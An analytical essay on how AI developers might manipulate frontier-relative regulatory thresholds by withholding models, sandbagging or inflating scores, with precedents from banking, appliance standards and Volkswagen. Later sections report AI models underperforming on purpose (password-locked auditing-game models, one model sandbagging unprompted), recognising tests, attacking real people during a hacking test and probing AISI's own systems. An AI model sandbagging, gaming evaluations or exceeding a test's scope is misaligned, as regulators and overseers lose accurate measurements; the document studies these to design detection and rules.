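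Naylor and colleagues attribute about €30 trillion of year-end cuts in derivatives to the surcharge. This is the face value of the contracts, not the money at risk, and it equals about 5 percent of the world total and half of the observed year-end fall. Derivatives make up less than 7 percent of a bank's score, so banks went to considerable trouble for a small reduction in that score. An earlier study they cite estimated that between 2014 and 2020, year-end cuts gave up to 13 banks a lower capital requirement and let three avoid the designation.

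The Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the largest American banks, disputes the evidence that banks do this to lower their surcharges. Some of the year-end fall surely has other causes, such as the holidays, but those also occurred before 2016 and don't explain why banks near a threshold changed their behaviour more than other banks.

The banks were apparently trying to lower their own requirements, and their competitors' higher scores were a side effect. An AI regulator should expect the same from developers. One that wants fewer duties and knows the measurement date has a reason to delay a release, even if it doesn't want to harm its rivals. Banks could rebuild their positions in January, just as A could release its model on 2 October.

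### Televisions that got better after the deadline

Japan's Top Runner programme, which began in 1998, sets future energy-efficiency standards largely from the best product on sale. A manufacturer that releases a very efficient television therefore helps set the standard that every manufacturer, including itself, must meet a few years later.

Amano and Ohashi (2018), in *Ratcheting, Competition, and the Diffusion of Technological Change*, studied the television efficiency standards that the regulator settled around February 2009 and enforced from April 2012. Their sales data covered 854 models, and six manufacturers accounted for 97 percent of sales. The efficiency of the best new models jumped just after the regulator settled the standards, as if manufacturers had been waiting until then to release them.

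The jump alone doesn't prove that manufacturers had held back. It appeared among televisions with full high-definition screens but not among the others, and technology was improving quickly anyway. Amano and Ohashi estimated each manufacturer's costs and simulated what it would have sold if it hadn't been able to influence the standard. They concluded that holding back was common. This conclusion depends on a complicated model of the industry, but it fits the pattern in the raw data. They found no sign that any manufacturer gained by pushing the standard up to hurt its rivals, even in the parts of the market where costs differed most.

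A simpler theoretical model suggests that this can cancel out a standard's energy savings. In *On dynamic standards for energy efficiency in differentiated duopoly* (Michaelis and Ziesemer, 2015), two firms sell an appliance in two periods, and the better product in the first period sets the minimum for the second. The leader lowers its product's efficiency before the regulator sets the standard, and its competitor follows. Both do better in the second period than they would have without the rule, and total energy use over the two periods doesn't change. Consumers still benefit, but only because the products become more alike and the firms have to compete harder on price.

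The Japanese regulator allows for expected progress when it sets standards, so it doesn't rely entirely on what manufacturers choose to sell. According to the IEA's *Japan-Top runner-Room AC,Split AC*, the 2010 standard for small air conditioners was 3 to 4 percent stricter than the best product of 2005.

The finding from televisions that companies delay good products when a regulator uses current products to set future obligations carries over to AI, but the effect on rivals does not. Television manufacturers that held back kept the standard loose for everyone, so their rivals benefited too. Under a duty on models near the frontier, a developer that holds back makes the rule stricter for the developers below it.

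### Companies that wanted tougher standards

Some companies have instead used a new technology to get stricter rules imposed on their rivals. *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) describes several cases. Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stronger efficiency rules. DuPont, which led in developing alternatives to ozone-depleting chemicals, planned to stop making those chemicals ahead of schedule. Some analysts thought it hoped to speed up regulation that would hurt competitors without alternatives.

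The oil company Unocal made the most money from withholding information to change its rivals' obligations. In 1991 it showed California's air regulator that cheap changes to petrol would reduce emissions, but it didn't mention that it had applied for patents on them. The regulator adopted standards that overlapped with the patents, and courts later allowed Unocal to collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners that infringed one of the patents. The Federal Trade Commission alleged in 2003 that Unocal officials had discussed internally how to bring this about.

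Puller also modeled when this motive is stronger than the ratchet effect. In the model, a regulator announces a pollution standard, firms invest in making compliance cheaper, the regulator revises the standard based on what they achieve, and the firms then compete. A monopolist invests nothing, because any progress would bring a tougher standard. The regulator then settles for removing 77 percent of the pollution per unit of output, instead of the 90 percent it could get by committing to a standard in advance.

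When two firms compete, a firm that holds back risks its rival innovating and prompting the regulator to set a standard the first firm can't meet cheaply. Both therefore invest almost as much as they would if the regulator had committed in advance, and society gets 99 percent of the possible benefit, compared with 83 percent under a monopoly. The advantage of competition shrinks when firms can copy each other. Once 80 percent of an innovation leaks to the competitor, neither firm invests. Puller warns that these numbers depend on his assumptions about costs and demand.

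This model is most relevant to a rule that asks developers to match the best safety practice. A developer with a safeguard that its rivals would find expensive might publish it early and press the regulator to require it, which would improve safety if the safeguard works. But the developer could also exaggerate the safeguard's benefits. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019) finds that companies sometimes obtain stricter standards for their own products by choosing what scientific information regulators see.

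### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations, mainly so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic said a general release would be dangerous because the model was so good at finding and exploiting such flaws. In June it released Claude Fable 5, which the technology site The Decoder describes as the first public model in the Mythos class.

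The restriction cost Anthropic about two months of general sales of its best kind of model. The loss may have been smaller than it looks, because selected customers had access and the publicity was valuable. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes Anthropic's work on defence, cybersecurity and public policy as parts of a safety narrative "that reinforces its market position". A chip shortage would also have been a reason to limit access to a large model. Both explanations give Anthropic a commercial motive, but neither involves its rivals' legal duties.

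Under a frontier-relative rule, the effect of Mythos Preview would have depended on whether a model counts as released when a few dozen organisations can use it. If it does, Mythos Preview would have raised the frontier in April. If release means general sale, the frontier would have stayed lower until June, and some developers below Anthropic might have had duties for two more months. A leader could exploit that ambiguity by selling its best model only to its largest customers, keeping much of the revenue while the model stayed out of the reference set.

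### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in the following months. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the September pause and the changes that followed. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

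A pause of this kind is costly because chips reserved for training sit idle unless the company finds other work for them. It is also a poor way to influence a frontier-relative rule, because it only delays the next model and leaves existing ones on the market. At Epoch AI's pace of 14 points a year, an 11-day delay lowers the frontier by about 0.4 points, far less than the uncertainty in any leading model's score.

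The timing also makes a hidden motive unlikely. The September pause followed an embarrassing incident that OpenAI had good reason to play down, and a company looking for a pretext could have picked a more flattering one.

### Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks

Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model from November to January is harder to interpret, because no incident forced it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company says it wants to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic says it would wait longer if necessary.

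Anthropic visibly gives something up by delaying. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to projects such as alignment. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

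Readers in the forum thread *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) were less sure. One asked whether it was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and already planned to spend the next weeks on their later training. Another was suspicious because the delay ends around when the new Congress takes office. A third replied that a false claim this public would probably provoke an employee to expose it. That is a fair argument against an outright lie, but a much weaker one against a delay that happened to suit the company's schedule.

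Mowshowitz doesn't accept Anthropic's record as proof either way. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term, sometimes doesn't, and at other times circumstances leave it no choice. A day before the announcement, *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) had argued that the company's real plan is to race to the most capable AI it can control and only then pause. CA23 expected Anthropic to have less than a month of lead left by then to use for the pause.

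How much Anthropic gave up depends on how far a late start delays the finished model. If everything after January happens six weeks later, the company's best model on a given date will be 1.6 points lower at the industry's pace, or 3.3 points lower at the faster trend that dprkay cited for Anthropic. But research continues in the meantime, so the later run can use better methods. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. If that is roughly right, Anthropic gave up much less than "six weeks" suggests, and the delay would barely change a rival's obligations.

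If only released models count, Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research does not directly affect rivals' obligations, because Anthropic can sell the model during the wait.

### Whether anyone has withheld a model to burden rivals

No public evidence shows that any developer has withheld or delayed a model to burden its rivals. The known cases have other explanations, and the delays in training were too short to change a threshold much.

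AI developers' good record under fixed thresholds is weak evidence of how they would behave under a moving one, because they have had almost nothing to gain from withholding a model. In practice the main AI laws still rely on fixed compute thresholds, so a developer that held back a model in 2026 would have lost sales without changing what those laws required of its competitors. Banks near a threshold, for example, had behaved much like the rest until the surcharge gave them a reason to act differently.

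Outsiders would also find it hard to recognise such a case, because a company that delays a model for safety would make the same announcement as one that delays it to keep a rival subject to a rule. The difference would be in internal messages, like those the Federal Trade Commission alleged at Unocal.

Slightly more has been written about a related suspicion, that companies favour the limits that would hurt them least. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move computing power from research to serving customers, which fits proposals to cap how much companies use for research. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) observes that cynics might point out that Meta is better at deploying mediocre products than at making breakthroughs. If so, such a cap would hurt Meta less than its rivals, much as efficiency rules hurt Whirlpool less. Leicht makes the point in passing and offers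 no evidence about Zuckerberg's motives, and a company can support a sensible rule for selfish reasons.

### The antitrust suit over a slowdown

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, alleging that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have if they were competing. They argue that this makes a subscription worth less. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

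The alleged agreement was made largely in public. On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support the same day. Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it needed to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting work.

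According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs say they have nothing against AI companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency to regulate them. That concession is sensible because American antitrust law gives companies wide freedom to lobby. A company may also normally decide by itself when to release a product. The plaintiffs therefore have to show that the four companies made an agreement. Public posts are unusual evidence of an agreement, because they could be an offer and its acceptance or just four executives expressing the same opinion.

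A somewhat similar case dates from the 1960s, when the Department of Justice accused American carmakers of conspiring to restrain competition in developing pollution controls, partly through joint research and shared patents. The two sides settled with a consent decree, a court order that both accept. Amano and Ohashi recount this case and a later one, in which carmakers told regulators that new emission limits "would simply not be possible". Two months after the government extended the deadlines, one big manufacturer announced that it could meet them.

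As of early December, there seem to be no public reports of a ruling, dismissal or settlement in the AI suit. The complaint is about subscribers, not other developers, and it doesn't allege that the companies wanted to make anyone subject to a rule.

Under a frontier-relative rule, though, an agreement among leaders could hurt rivals more than one company acting alone. Suppose A and B both withhold their best models and keep selling older ones at 148 and 144. C's 150 becomes the frontier, and the line falls to 142. The rule then covers all four developers, but A and B have duties only for their older models, while C and D have duties for their best ones.

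## Deliberate underperformance and inflated scores in capability tests

A regulator can get the wrong score for a developer's best model even when everyone can use it. Elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test, takes time and skill, and testers who put in too little of either will score the model too low. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, can also lower a score. The developer may have arranged it, or the model may do it unprompted. A developer that wants an impressive score can also inflate it.

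Suppose the true scores of developers A, B, C and D are 160, 155, 150 and 145, the margin is 8, and only A's score can be wrong.

| What happens to A's model | Measured score | Line | Rule covers | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers measure it correctly | 160 | 152 | A and B | nobody |
| Testers make too little effort | 157 | 149 | A, B and C | nobody directly, but C has to pay |
| A makes it underperform | 146 | 147 | B and C | A |
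| It underperforms unprompted | 146 | 147 | B and C | A, without having done anything |
| A inflates its score | 164 | 156 | A | A attracts customers, and B escapes its duty |

Sandbagging costs A much less than withholding the model would. Customers still get the model's full ability, so A loses few sales, though the low score may put some buyers off. B needs to sandbag even less than A does. If B's model tests at 151 instead of 155, B escapes without moving the frontier. On a benchmark with the steepness of 4 used earlier, that means getting 34 percent of the questions right instead of 50 percent.

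A rule that applies to models near the frontier discourages some score inflation. If C inflates its score from 150 to 153, the rule will apply to it. But A has to comply anyway, so the rule doesn't discourage A from inflating its score.

### Too little effort

A score can be far too low even when nobody is hiding anything. GPT-6.2 Astra gained almost 30 points on ARC-AGI-3 from a different set-up. Outside testers who get only ten business days, as METR did with Claude Mythos 5.1, can't try many set-ups.

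How hard a developer works to raise a model's score also depends on who wants the result. Before a launch, a developer adjusts the instructions and the surrounding software until its model does as well as possible. It has much less reason to do this for a regulator who will use the score to impose a duty on it. A regulator could check for this by comparing the developer's advertised score with the one it submits for the same benchmark.

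### Models told to do badly

In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues became the first to demonstrate sandbagging in modern language models. They instructed leading models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, to answer wrongly if a correct answer might reveal dangerous information. The models then did worse on questions about dangerous subjects while keeping most of their general ability. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with earlier research on ape language, notes that such a model "clearly knows the answer", because it gives it readily under other instructions. The experiment therefore shows that models can underperform selectively when told to, but not that they are inclined to.

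Van der Weij and colleagues also got models to perform at about the level of a weaker system. This is a bigger problem for a frontier-relative rule than a model that answers everything wrong, because a score far below chance can reveal that the failure is deliberate. Psychologists use the same principle to catch people who fake poor memory. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing will get about 25 right by guessing, and will get 14 or fewer less than once in a hundred attempts. Someone who scores 5 almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them.

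The principle works less well on models. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models, when told to underperform, favoured answers in particular positions instead of avoiding the correct ones. A model that always picks the second of four options will score about 25% if the correct answers are evenly spread, which is the same score that guessing would produce. A model that imitates a slightly weaker one will stay well above chance, and a drop of a few points can be enough to escape a frontier-relative rule.

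### The auditing games

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether evaluators could catch models deliberately trained to sandbag. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest between two teams of three or four people. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging, and on which tests, without knowing how the red team had made them.

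The red team trained two of the models, Cedar and Oak, to do worse unless their input contained a password. Both were versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and learned to imitate an 8-billion-parameter one. Cedar imitated the smaller model on many kinds of task, but Oak did so only on hacking exercises. Both kept their original ability, since a sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one test.

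The other three models did not deliberately underperform. The red team had trained distracting habits into two of them. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. The third, Yew, was the small Llama model, padded to look bigger.

In the first round, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read the models' answers, change their instructions and use probes, which are simple programs trained to detect dishonesty from the numbers inside a model. The team classified one of the five models correctly. It estimated a greater than 90 percent chance that each honest model was sandbagging, and was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

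In the second round, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It classified two of the five models correctly, still slightly worse than tossing a coin. It caught Cedar and cleared Maple, but dropped its correct suspicion of Oak because it had no time to train that model on the hacking exercises.

The table includes what Taylor and colleagues learned afterwards, when they knew which models were which.

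| Method | Result on the two sandbagging models | Result on honest models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the answers and reasoning | found nothing suspicious in Cedar, some signs in Oak | many false alarms |
| Changing the instructions | little gain for Cedar, more for Oak | some gained as much as the sandbaggers |
| Probes for deception | pointed to Cedar, failed on Oak | double negatives set them off |
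| Training on one correct answer from the same test | recovered all the hidden ability | sometimes gained 10 points or more |
| Training on a different test | worked on Cedar, not on Oak | some gains |

Training the models not to refuse requests recovered none of their hidden performance. Taylor and colleagues also tried four methods after the game, including adding random noise to a model's internal signals, and found no strong evidence that any of them would have let the blue team win.

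The probes did better than the blue team's verdicts suggest. They consistently gave Cedar high scores for deception, but the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. That caution was reasonable. According to the review of earlier research in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), probes behave differently from model to model and have trouble recognising kinds of deception they weren't trained on.

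The blue team expected a model of Yew's apparent size to do better, so it mistook ordinary errors for deliberate ones. A regulator who knows that a company spent a great deal on a training run could easily do the same with a model that is just less capable than expected.

### What one correct answer recovered

For each test, the blue team repeatedly trained the suspect model on a record of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, solving one problem. Training on that single example recovered all of Cedar's hidden capability. Taylor and colleagues later found that the same training would have raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by about 35 points.

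But Oak had been hiding only 13 points, according to the password test, so the training had apparently taught the model something as well as unlocking it. Honest models also improved with training. Baobab, for example, gained 10 points on a hard science test. A large gain after training therefore doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging.

Someone applying a frontier-relative rule needs a correct score more than they need to know who cheated, and training is much better at providing the score. Training also improves honest models, but this matters little if every developer's model gets the same training. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training for now to remove possible sandbagging.

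Training a model to stop underperforming would be harder with the most capable model. Testers would need permission to train it, which outside evaluators usually don't get. They would also need a correct answer to train it on, and no stronger model exists to supply one. A person could write an answer to a short problem, but would struggle to write one for a task that takes an expert two months.

The experiment can't give a general detection rate because it covered only one blue team and ten models, five of them from an easier practice game. In that game, the blue team caught one of two sandbagging models, was moderately suspicious of the other and accused no honest model. The red team had put less effort into disguising those sandbagging models, so detection seems to depend heavily on the quality of the disguise. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to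 unlock than models that underperform for reasons of their own.

If a model deliberately scored 37 percent on every benchmark when it could have scored 50, it would lose about three points on Epoch AI's index (again with a steepness of 4). That is more than twice the gap between first and fourth place in September.

### Underperformance that nobody ordered

*Lessons from a Chimp* describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and told it that nobody would deploy it if it got more than half the answers right. They didn't tell it to do badly, but it did worse than it had without the warning and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

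That situation was artificial. When AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in late 2025, it had found that models could sandbag when prompted but had no evidence that they attempted it spontaneously, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). That finding is now a year old, and leading models have improved a lot since. Developers have begun to look for the problem themselves. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical and biological risks.

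A developer can also cause sandbagging by accident. Taylor and colleagues mention that an attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a model may only hide it, and that training a model not to refuse openly may leave it giving poor answers instead. In both cases, the developer may believe the low score is accurate.

### When a model suspects a test

If a model can tell when it is being tested, it can hold back in tests and nowhere else. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's December findings, describes a test the institute ran before Claude Mythos 5.2 came out. In 96 percent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of how it behaves. Earlier models were less open about such suspicions. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that researchers examined Mythos Preview's internal workings and found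 that it suspected a test in about 29 percent of behavioural test transcripts without writing it down.

A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that thought. Anthropic had an investigator with similar tools examine transcripts of its own behavioural tests, and a judge rated each transcript from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives almost no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

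A model that suspects it is being tested may try harder, which could raise its capability score. During a hacking test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. Suspecting a simulation didn't make it hold back.

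The 96 percent figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2's capability scores are too low. AISI was testing the model's behaviour, not the limits of its ability, and recognising a test need not lower a score, since most people who know they are sitting an exam do their best. But testers can no longer assume that a leading model won't recognise a test. They could measure the effect by presenting the same tasks once as an exam and once as ordinary work, then comparing the scores. If the scores match, test awareness probably isn't distorting them, at least for those tasks.

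### How road tests caught Volkswagen

From 2008 to 2015, Volkswagen misled regulators by selling diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and ran the pollution controls at full strength only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides.

The people who exposed this weren't looking for fraud. John German of the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, expected diesel cars in the United States to be fairly clean because American limits were stricter than European ones, and he hoped that testing them would help improve cars in Europe. Researchers at West Virginia University drove the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment on board. They measured emissions up to 35 times the legal limit from cars that had passed the official test.

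Further investigation uncovered the software, and the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a notice of violation in September 2015. In 2016 the EU added road measurements with portable equipment to the approval process for new car models.

Comparing test results with performance in ordinary use can expose cheating whether a company wants its product to look better than it is, as Volkswagen did, or worse, as a sandbagging developer does. An outsider can buy access to a released model through an ordinary account, give it real work and compare the results with its official score. If customers regularly get more out of the model than the regulator did, something was wrong with the test. For an unreleased model, an embedded evaluator could compare the test results with the work the company's own staff get from it.

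A developer could defeat this check by hiding the model's full ability from customers too, for example by locking it behind a password. But the developer would then lose the sales that a better model brings, and would in effect be withholding the model.

Delay is a bigger limitation. The agency issued its notice about 16 months after the road tests were published in May 2014. At 14 points a year, the AI frontier would rise by almost 19 points in that time, and the false score would have affected several quarterly readings. Abilities are also harder to measure than exhaust gas, since someone has to find realistic tasks and grade the results.

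### Twenty-seven versions of one model

The best evidence on inflated scores comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by popular vote. A visitor enters a request, gets answers from two randomly chosen anonymous models and picks the better one (Willison, 2025, *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*). The votes produce a rating like those in chess. Willison writes that billions of dollars of investment were being judged on these ratings.

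Some companies could privately test several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and withdraw the scores they didn't like. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta tested 27 versions this way before releasing Llama 4. If a company publishes only the best of many results, the published score will be too high even when every vote is honest.

If all 27 versions are equally good and each gets 3,000 votes against opponents of the same strength, chance gives each rating a standard deviation of about 6 points. The highest of the 27 ratings will on average be about two standard deviations too high, so the company gains about 13 points from luck alone.

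*The Leaderboard Illusion* suggested that testing several versions of a model before release could raise its rating by more than 100 points. The leaderboard's operators, now called Arena, disputed this, and the calculation supports them for gains due to luck alone. Larger gains are possible if the versions really differ, since the company can then keep the one that voters like best. That is ordinary product development if the company releases that version. Meta did not release the version of Llama 4 that ranked near the top of the leaderboard. That version was tuned for conversation, and the model whose weights Meta published ranked much lower.

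Companies could also train on data from the site. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated that Google had received 19.2 percent of the data and OpenAI 20.4 percent. It found that even limited additional data could improve results on ArenaHard, a set of similar questions, by up to 112 percent. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's operators said they planned to improve the site, but objected that the paper had undercounted open models by leaving out open-weight models such as Llama. They put the share of open models on the leaderboard at 40.9 percent, not 8.8 percent.

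Picking the highest-scoring version would distort a capability index in the same way. If a repeated test had as much random error as the leading models' scores on Epoch AI's index, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions would score nearly four points too high. With a margin of 8, that would raise the line from 152 to almost 156 and release developer B, whose score of 155 would then fall below it. The bias disappears if the developer must name one version before testing, or if a fresh test of the chosen version replaces the first score.

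### What a score can prove

A high score shows that a model has an ability, provided that the questions were new to the model, the version tested is the one in use, and the model did not cheat. One of AISI's hacking tests was impossible to solve because of a configuration error, and a model taking it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. AISI treats the number of attempts it detected across its tests as a minimum, because its monitoring may have missed some.

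If those conditions hold, later failures don't invalidate the result. Cedar did badly whenever the password was missing, but its scores with the password had already shown what it could do.

A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, but it may also mean that the testers didn't try hard enough, or that the developer or the model is hiding the ability. Testers can make these other explanations less likely by trying several set-ups, training the model on a correct answer and checking how it performs in ordinary use. If none of this raises the score, the low result is fairly convincing, but it isn't proof, because someone may later find a better method.

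This asymmetry affects the kinds of rule differently. A developer that claims an exemption because its model is no better than what is already available has to show that the model can't do more, which is harder to prove. A duty on models near the frontier depends on the model's own score and the top model's score, and either may be too low. Suppose A's model tests at 157 and B's at 151. The line is then 149, so B has to comply. But if B's score is right and A's model later scores 160 with a better set-up, the line should have been 152, and B never owed the duty.

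## Rule designs tested against hidden and manipulated frontiers

The best models from developers A, B, C and D score 160, 155, 150 and 145. With a margin of 8 and honest reporting, the line is 152 and the rule covers A and B. Developer A can distort that result in three ways.

| A's move | Apparent frontier | Line | Rule covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds: keeps the 160 model for its staff and sells one that scores 148 | 155 | 147 | A's old model, B and C |
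| Inflates: reports 170 | 170 | 162 | A |
| Sandbags: sells the 160 model but makes it test at 146 | 155 | 147 | B and C |

The rule may fail to apply its duty to A's best model, and it may also treat B or C wrongly. Most changes to the rule fix only one of these errors.

### Adding a fixed score

A fixed threshold can increase or reduce the number of models a rule covers. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* makes this point about California's SB 1047, where a capability test brought in more models and a cost test added later excluded some.

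Suppose a frontier-relative rule also covers every model that scores 154 or more. If A claims 170, the relative line rises to 162, but B still has to comply because it scores 155. Suppose the rule also exempts every model below 151. If A withholds or sandbags, the relative line drops to 147, but C stays exempt at 150. The two fixed scores keep the line between 151 and 154, whatever A does. They prevent A from changing whether the rule covers B and C, but they don't help it cover A's hidden or underperforming model.

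Fixed scores also go out of date quickly. If every developer gains 14 points in a year, their scores become 174, 169, 164 and 159. The relative line should then be 166, but the fixed threshold of 154 covers all four. Someone would have to raise both fixed scores by about 3.5 points a quarter. Maldonado wants Congress to have CAISI develop and update a capability-based definition. The Institute for Law and AI suggests keeping an agency from stretching such a power by writing the law's purpose into the definition, so that updates can cover only the most advanced models or those that materially raise a named risk.

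The fixed threshold could instead be an amount of training compute, which a model can't lower by answering badly. If A's model took 6 × 10²⁶ operations to train and the rule covers any model above 3 × 10²⁶, whatever its score, A gains nothing for itself by sandbagging. Transformer describes a lighter version, in which regulators test every model above a compute threshold but restrict only those found to be dangerous. Both versions miss leading models that come from small training runs, as most of the Claude models released in 2026 did.

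### A frontier that never falls

A regulator could keep using the highest score it has ever recorded, even if the developer later withdraws the model. If A released its 160 model in June and withdrew it in September, the line would stay at 152 and C would stay exempt. But if A never released or declared the model, the highest recorded score is B's 155 and the line is 147, just as under the ordinary rule.

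This design makes inflated scores more harmful. If A claims 170 and nobody corrects it, the line stays at 162 until the real frontier passes 170, which takes about eight and a half months at 14 points a year. B takes six months to climb from 155 to 162 and has no duties until then. The rule therefore has to let the regulator lower the frontier when it finds a score was false, but not when a developer withdraws a model.

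Honest errors also inflate a record score over time. The 90 percent intervals around the leaders' scores on Epoch AI's index imply a typical error of about two points. If a regulator scored one unchanged model four times, with independent errors, and always kept the highest result, that score would be two points too high on average. The regulator should note which model holds the record and recalculate that model's score from all the data in each new edition of the index.

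### Using the second-highest score

Auctioneers sometimes charge the winner the second-highest bid, so that the winner can't change the price by bidding more. A regulator can similarly measure the margin from the score of the second-best developer's model. That score is 155 here, so a margin of 3 gives the usual line of 152.

If A claims 170, the second-highest score is still 155, so the line doesn't move. If A withholds its model, the remaining scores are 155, 150, 148 and 145, so the second-highest becomes 150 and the line falls to 147. The same happens if A sandbags. The design therefore stops one developer from raising the line, but not from lowering it.

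It also makes shading harder for B. Under the ordinary rule, B escapes by scoring just under 152, a little over three points below its true score. Under this rule, the line falls with B's score as long as B is second-highest. If B tests at 151, the line is 148 and B still has to comply. To escape, B has to test below 147, more than eight points under its true score, because C's 150 then sets the line at 147.

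The regulator should count only one model per developer. Otherwise A could report two models, at 170 and 169, and still move the line. Two developers acting together could also move it. If A really jumped to 175, B would keep its duties, although the ordinary rule would release it. That would be a fault only if B's model became less dangerous when A's improved.

The second-highest score can also be used to limit how far developers may go beyond the frontier. If the limit were 5 points above the highest score, A's false 170 would allow every developer to build up to 175. Setting it 5 points above the second-highest score keeps it at 160.

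Epoch AI's database defines frontier models by rank alone, as those among the top five by training compute at release. A rule covering the top two developers would work much like one based on the second-highest score. If A inflated its score, A and B would keep their ranks, but withholding or sandbagging would move C into second place. The rule would also cover the runner-up even if it were 40 points behind.

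### Measuring from an older frontier

At 14 points a year, an eight-point margin equals a lag of about seven months. The rule could therefore cover every model at least as good as the best one on sale seven months ago, which scored 152.

Nothing A does today can change that number. If A claims 170, testers have seven months to check the claim before it affects anyone. If A withholds or sandbags, the threshold stays at 152 and C remains exempt for now, but A's best model escapes the rule. Every developer also knows its threshold seven months in advance, which removes much of the uncertainty of a moving threshold.

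Withholding a model affects the line only seven months later. Suppose each developer gains eight points in that time, to reach 168, 163, 158 and 153. If A had released its 160 model on time, the line would now be 160 and C would be exempt. Because A withheld it, the line is 155 and C has to comply. But A loses sales by withholding the model, and can't know in advance which rivals will be near the line seven months later, so the scheme is much less attractive than it would be if it moved the line within a week.

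A lag helps most against lies that are exposed before it ends. Customers who find that A's model does far better than its official score may expose the sandbagging in time, although the Volkswagen case took more than seven months to come to light.

### Counting models from the end of training

If a model counts as soon as its developer has trained it, or first uses it for real work, withholding it from customers no longer affects which developers the rule covers. A's 160 model stays in the reference set, the line stays at 152, and the rule covers A and B. To get the advantage it used to get by withholding the model, A would have to make a false declaration, which is easier to punish legally than a late product launch.

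The same change could let developers inflate their scores. Anyone can buy a released model and check its score, but A could claim 170 for a model that outsiders can't use. A declared score should therefore affect B's and C's duties only after someone independent has tested the model.

### When a developer refuses access

Suppose A admits that it has a new model but won't let anyone test it. An auditor can still estimate the new model's score from A's earlier models and pace of progress. A's pretraining loss also helps, if the auditor has it, because Kaplan says loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The loss won't show what reinforcement learning added after that.

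The estimate will be rough. The earlier example applied METR's range for Anthropic's speed-up to a company whose best model scored 150 six months ago, which gave estimates from 159 to 171. If the auditor used the upper figure for A, A would have to comply. Under a rule that imposes heavier duties for higher scores, A would also gain nothing by refusing unless its model scored above 171.

American anti-dumping law works in a similar way. When a foreign exporter won't hand over its data, the Commerce Department may use the available facts that are worst for the exporter.

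The upper estimate shouldn't set the line for anyone else. A frontier of 171 would put the line at 163 and exempt B, so A could help B by keeping the auditors out. Leaving A out would put the line at 147 and cover C. A fairer solution is to keep the last line the auditors verified, 152, and raise it by 3.5 points a quarter until A lets them in. Refusing then leaves A worse off and its rivals roughly where they were.

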